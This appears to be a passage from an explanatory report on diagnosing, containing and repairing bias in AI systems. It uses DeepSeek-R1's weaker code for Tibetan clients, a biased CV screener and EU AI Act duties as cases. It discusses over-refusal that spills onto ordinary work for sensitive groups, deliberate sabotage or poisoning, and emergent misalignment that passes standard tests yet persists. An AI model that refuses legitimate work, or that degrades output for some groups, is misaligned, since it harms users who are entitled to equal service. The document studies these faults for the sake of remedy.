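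In the most direct experiment, researchers would train three copies of a small open model. One would learn to refuse questions about an invented, harmless group, another would learn false and hostile claims about it, and a control would learn neither. The researchers would then ask all three to write ordinary code for that group.

| Explanation | Code for obscure, uncontroversial clients | Other harmful answers for sensitive groups | Which small copy writes worse code |
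|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Normal | Yes | Mainly the one trained on hostile claims |
| Deliberate sabotage | Normal | Only if someone planted them | Neither |
| Thin training data | Less secure | No, only weaker answers | Neither |
| Spillover from refusals | Normal | Mostly refusals and careless answers | The one trained to refuse |

Researchers can also directly test the effect of R1's learned political bias. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a pattern of activity inside a DeepSeek-R1 model that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government. Researchers can strengthen or weaken this pattern. If weakening it made code for Tibetan clients safer without changing other code, political training would be a likely cause. That would not rule out sabotage, because a skilled saboteur could imitate any of these results. Only DeepSeek's training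 data and internal records could settle whether the flaws were intentional.

### What to do under each explanation

Under any of these explanations, users should leave irrelevant details about the client out of the prompt and have someone check the code before they use it. Other steps depend on the cause.

| Explanation | User | DeepSeek | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Avoid R1 for any work that has to mention these groups, not only code | Retrain from a version that predates the political training, without the harmful examples | Require tests of many kinds of task with politically sensitive words |
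| Deliberate sabotage | Stop using R1 and recheck all the code it has written | Preserve the records, find who did it and return to a clean version | Bar the model from critical systems and warn existing users |
| Thin training data | Give R1 detailed security requirements and examples | Add secure programs for a wider range of clients | Require developers to publish error rates by group |
| Spillover from refusals | Use another model when R1 refuses or gives a careless answer | Train R1 to do ordinary work for these groups | Treat refusals of ordinary service as possible discrimination |

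DeepSeek should not try to fix emergent misalignment just by adding good examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure code. After any repair, DeepSeek would therefore have to repeat the tests with the sensitive words included.

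In China, the regulator's own rules may have contributed to the problem. They require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. If spillover is the cause, the regulator could clarify that these rules do not require a model to refuse ordinary work for a Tibetan or Uyghur client.

Australia, South Korea and Taiwan have banned DeepSeek from government devices. Regulators elsewhere have reasons for caution independent of CrowdStrike's result, since NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes security weaknesses and censorship in the company's models. But if R1's answers did pass the bias to the smaller model, a ban on DeepSeek's own products would not cover models that other companies train on those answers.

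## Choosing a response before the cause is certain

Finding out why a system is biased can take weeks, and the system can harm people the whole time if it is left running. Its operator should therefore separate containment, which limits the harm now, from repair, which removes the cause. An operator can stop a CV screener from rejecting applicants without knowing why it is biased, but the choice between a new prompt and a new model depends on the cause.

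### Limiting the harm

| Option | Speed | Harm it prevents | Harm it can cause | Risk to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the system | Minutes | All further harm from its outputs | Everyone loses the service, and the replacement may be biased too | Low, if nobody wipes the servers |
| Human review | Days, if staff need training | Most, if reviewers decide without seeing the output | Delay, cost and the reviewers' own biases | Low, but their decisions can get mixed up with the model's |
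| Earlier version | Minutes to hours | All, if that version predates the fault | Old bugs and security holes return | High, if it overwrites the current version |
| Restricted use | Hours to days | Only harm in the excluded uses | People in the excluded uses lose the service | Medium, because fewer new cases show the gap |

The best response depends on what people would get without the model. The diagnostic model, for example, was right for 84% of group A and 69% of group B. If doctors working without it were right 65% of the time for both groups, pausing it would close the gap by lowering accuracy for both. Keeping the model and having a second doctor check group B's hard cases would be better.

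A hiring tool is easier to pause, because people can read the CVs instead. They should not see the screener's recommendation first, since participants in the University of Washington experiment largely followed a biased system. The employer could also withdraw the screener only from the types of job where the gap is largest. Sending only applicants with certain names to human reviewers would be a mistake, because the employer would be deliberately treating the groups differently.

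### Keeping the evidence

The operator can pause the system first, because a pause changes nothing inside it. Before changing anything else, the operator should save the same evidence as for suspected poisoning, along with the full prompts, pipeline code and server settings. If engineers overwrite June's weights with January's, they can no longer run the two versions on each other's inputs. If the software deletes logs after 30 days, investigators who start 40 days after the gap opened will not find that day in the logs. The operator should switch off automatic deletion and, if another company hosts the model, ask it to keep the current version.

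Engineers should also make one repair at a time so they know which change closed the gap and which ones they can safely reverse.

### Matching six repairs to six causes

In this table, "nothing" means the repair leaves the cause in place, although it may hide the gap for a while. The entries are judgements based on the evidence about each cause, not results from a single experiment.

| Cause | Correct or add data from the usual sources | Drop the suspect source and return to a clean version | Recalibrate on recent cases | Stop the loop and restart from earlier weights | Adjust the combined system | Restore the old prompt |
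|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data bias | Works, if it targets the right fault in the data | Nothing | Harm: fits the scores more closely to faulty labels | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Data poisoning | Harm: brings in more poisoned examples | Works | Nothing | Nothing, unless those weights are clean | Nothing | Nothing |
| Distribution shift | Harm: fits the model more closely to the old setting | Harm: an older model may suit the new cases even less | Works | Harm: discards recent examples of the new cases | Nothing | Nothing |
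| Feedback loop | Nothing lasting, because the model keeps adding its own labels | Nothing lasting, because the loop starts again | Harm: learns again from cases the model influenced | Works | Nothing | Nothing |
| Component interaction | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Works | Nothing, unless the prompt is one of the parts |
| Added prompt text | Nothing | Nothing | Harm: opens the reverse gap once someone removes the text | Nothing | Harm: opens the reverse gap once someone removes the text | Works |

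Recalibration is the riskiest repair to try without a diagnosis, because it does harm under three of the other five causes. Restoring the old prompt takes minutes and does no harm under any of the other causes. It is a sensible first attempt even when the prompt is not the most likely cause, provided that someone has saved the new prompt.

### When another test is worth the delay

The diagnosis of the CV screener gave an 82.9% chance that added prompt text caused its ten-point gap. Suppose the added text also contains job requirements the employer needs, so the employer can't simply go back to the old prompt. The costs below, like the others in this example, are invented.

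| Cause | Probability | Cost of the matching repair |
|---|---|---|
| Added prompt text | 82.9% | €2,000 to rewrite the text |
| Component interaction | 13.1% | €30,000 |
| Data poisoning | 2.2% | €150,000 |
| Distribution shift | 1.5% | €40,000 |
| Training-data bias | 0.3% | €200,000 |
| Feedback loop | 0.1% | €120,000 |

Making all six repairs would cost €542,000, and some of them could do harm. The realistic options are to rewrite the prompt now or to spend a week and €3,000 on a further test. For simplicity, we assume the test always identifies the cause.

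The screener reads 1,000 CVs a week, half of them from applicants with the disfavoured names. With a ten-point gap, 50 of those applicants lose an interview each week. If the employer values each lost interview at €400, the weekly loss is €20,000. Having people read the CVs instead, at 15 minutes each and €20 an hour, would cost €5,000 a week and avoid that loss, assuming these readers show no gap of their own.

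If the engineer rewrites the prompt and the cause is something else, the new wording might still pass a quick check. Suppose the employer's next full test is four weeks away. The mistake then costs €2,000 for the useless rewrite and €80,000 for four more weeks of harm. The employer has to pay for the right repair in the end either way, so that cost drops out of the comparison. Testing first is cheaper if

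(1 − p) × M > T + d × D

Here p is the probability that the planned repair is right, M is the cost of a mistake, T is the cost of the test, d is the number of weeks the test takes, and D is the cost of each week of waiting.

| During the test | Cost of testing first | Expected cost of a mistake if p = 82.9% | Expected cost of a mistake if p = 64.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screener keeps running | €23,000 | €14,000 | €29,000 |
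| People read the CVs | €8,000 | €14,000 | €29,000 |

If the screener keeps running, the engineer should rewrite the prompt at once, because a week's delay is worse than the risk of being wrong. If people are reading the CVs instead, the test is worth the delay. If the engineer had restored the whole pipeline and not just the text, the probability of a prompt fault would be 64.6%. That leaves enough doubt to make the test worth the delay even while the screener runs.

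If the employer ran the full test every week, a mistake would cost €22,000 instead of €82,000, and the expected cost at 82.9% would fall to about €3,800. Rewriting the prompt immediately would then be cheaper, even with people reading the CVs.

An unlikely cause can justify its own test if missing it would be very expensive. Suppose that overlooking an attacker who still has access would cost €1 million. If the probability of poisoning is 2.2%, the expected loss is about €22,000, which is more than enough to pay for a check.

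The figure of €400 per lost interview is as much a moral judgement as an estimate. If people are reading the CVs, the engineer should be 90% sure of the cause before skipping the test at that figure, and 98% sure at €2,000.

### Confirming the repair

The first check is to repeat the test that found the gap, on the same CVs. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 CVs now get an interview only under one set of names and 80 only under the other. The gap is zero, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, but the decision still differs between the two names on 160 CVs. If the numbers were 20 and 20, the gap would again be zero, with a margin of 1.2 points, but only 40 decisions would differ. The engineer should therefore look at both the gap and the number of decisions that differ. Running identical CVs twice shows how many decisions change through randomness alone.

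The second check should use CVs, groups and settings that were not used in the repair. An engineer who keeps trying new wordings on the same CVs will eventually find one that looks fair by luck. Suppose 20 wordings each leave a true gap of 3 points, and each measurement has an independent error with a margin of 2.5 points. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one wording will show a gap of less than 1 point. The employer should also test age, gender and dialect, other types of job, and stricter limits on how many candidates to accept. In Amsterdam, reweighting by nationality left the gap between men and women in place.

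Finally, the employer should watch for the gap to return, especially after the kind of event that caused it. A gap caused by a feedback loop can reopen at the next model update, one caused by poisoning at the next delivery of data, and one caused by a component interaction when someone replaces a filter. Routine monitoring needs a strict threshold, because weekly tests at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a year on a system with no gap. At a 0.1% level, the chance of any false alarm in a year is about 5%.

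### Who must act, and what EU law requires

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on a system's provider, usually its developer, and on its deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including employment (National Law Review), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

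Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A thorough repair could count as a significant change, so the owner of an old, biased system may have a reason to prefer a superficial repair.

| Cause | Who should act first | Closest duty under the Act |
|---|---|---|
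| Training-data bias | The developer, using the data supplier's records | Examine the data for bias and correct it |
| Data poisoning | The security team, then the developer | Prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data |
| Distribution shift | The deployer, who sees the new cases first | Use data that suit the setting |
| Feedback loop | The developer, while the deployer marks decisions the model influenced | Reduce the risk of biased outputs affecting later inputs |
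| Component interaction | Whoever joined the parts | Make the system resilient to faults that arise from its interaction with other systems |
| Added prompt text | Whoever controls the text, with the security team if the edit was unauthorised | General duties to correct faults and resist tampering |

*Article 10* (European Commission) sets rules for data, including how people labelled them, what they are supposed to measure, and the places and people the system will serve. *Article 15* of the Act covers data poisoning, as well as feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. Article 10 also requires developers to look for bias where outputs influence later inputs, which can include models retrained in occasional batches. Developers will also need written agreements with suppliers of models, tools and services about the information and technical access the suppliers must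 provide. Without such access, a developer may be unable to trace a fault to its source.

For a suspected attack, the security team can also use the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, the American standards agency. It classifies attacks on both predictive and generative AI, which range from poisoned training data to manipulated inputs, according to HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*. The taxonomy can help the team work out what an attacker could have reached, but it is little help with prejudiced labels or a change in applicants because it covers only attacks.

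The Act requires deployers and providers to act on a suspected problem even if they don't yet know its cause. Under *Article 26* (European Commission), deployers must suspend a system and tell the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, though that minimum may be too short to capture a feedback loop that widens a gap over several years. *Article 20* (European Commission) requires providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that they have reason to think breaks the rules. If the system presents a risk, they must also investigate the causes immediately.

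Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, according to the law firm Freshfields, and A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example. Under *Article 73* (European Commission), a "reasonable likelihood" that the system caused the incident is enough to require a report. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, or two days for a widespread infringement. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

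The 2026 delay did not change the reporting article's start date of 2 August 2026. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not take effect until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear what providers must report in the meantime.

The law also affects how an employer can check a repair. A new article in it allows providers and deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends, which makes it harder to check later whether the gap has returned. Paired tests with invented CVs avoid this problem because they contain no real applicant's ethnicity.

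### Does the cause matter to the people affected?

The harm to an applicant who lost an interview is the same whether the fault lay in a prompt, a poisoned file or an assessor's prejudice. One could therefore object that affected people deserve a remedy whatever the cause, and that a long diagnosis gives the company an excuse to delay.

The Act does little to address this objection. Deman (2026) argues in the thesis *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* that the Act is a product-safety law that treats bias as a technical fault and leaves discrimination to existing EU law. Deman also identifies a gap in its coverage of "emergent bias", a kind of bias that arises when a system is in use. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Deman notes, families could not understand the decisions or exercise their legal rights because the system was opaque.

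The objection is right about the first step, which needs no diagnosis. Suppose the screener ran with its ten-point gap for three weeks and read the CVs of 1,500 applicants with the disfavoured names. The employer can run each CV again under a favoured name. In the original test, 13% of CVs got an interview only under the favoured names. At that rate, about 195 of these applicants would have got an interview under a favoured name. Reading their CVs by hand would take about 49 hours and cost less than €1,000. This would not help applicants if the job has already been filled, so the employer may also owe compensation.

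But the cause affects who else deserves a remedy. If a prompt edit opened the gap, the employer needs to review only the applications received since that edit. If prejudiced labels caused it, the employer may have to review every application since the screener launched. Testing with swapped names would also miss people harmed through a proxy, such as the patients whose health-care scores reflected their past costs. If a supplier's poisoned data caused the gap, applicants to the supplier's other customers may have lost interviews too.

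The cause can also affect legal liability. Under the EU definition that Deman quotes, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A paired test that changes only the name comes close to that comparison. If the screener instead relies on a neutral feature that disadvantages one group, the employer may be able to argue that the feature is justified. The employer can reconsider the 195 applicants at once, before settling whether the feature is justified or who should pay.
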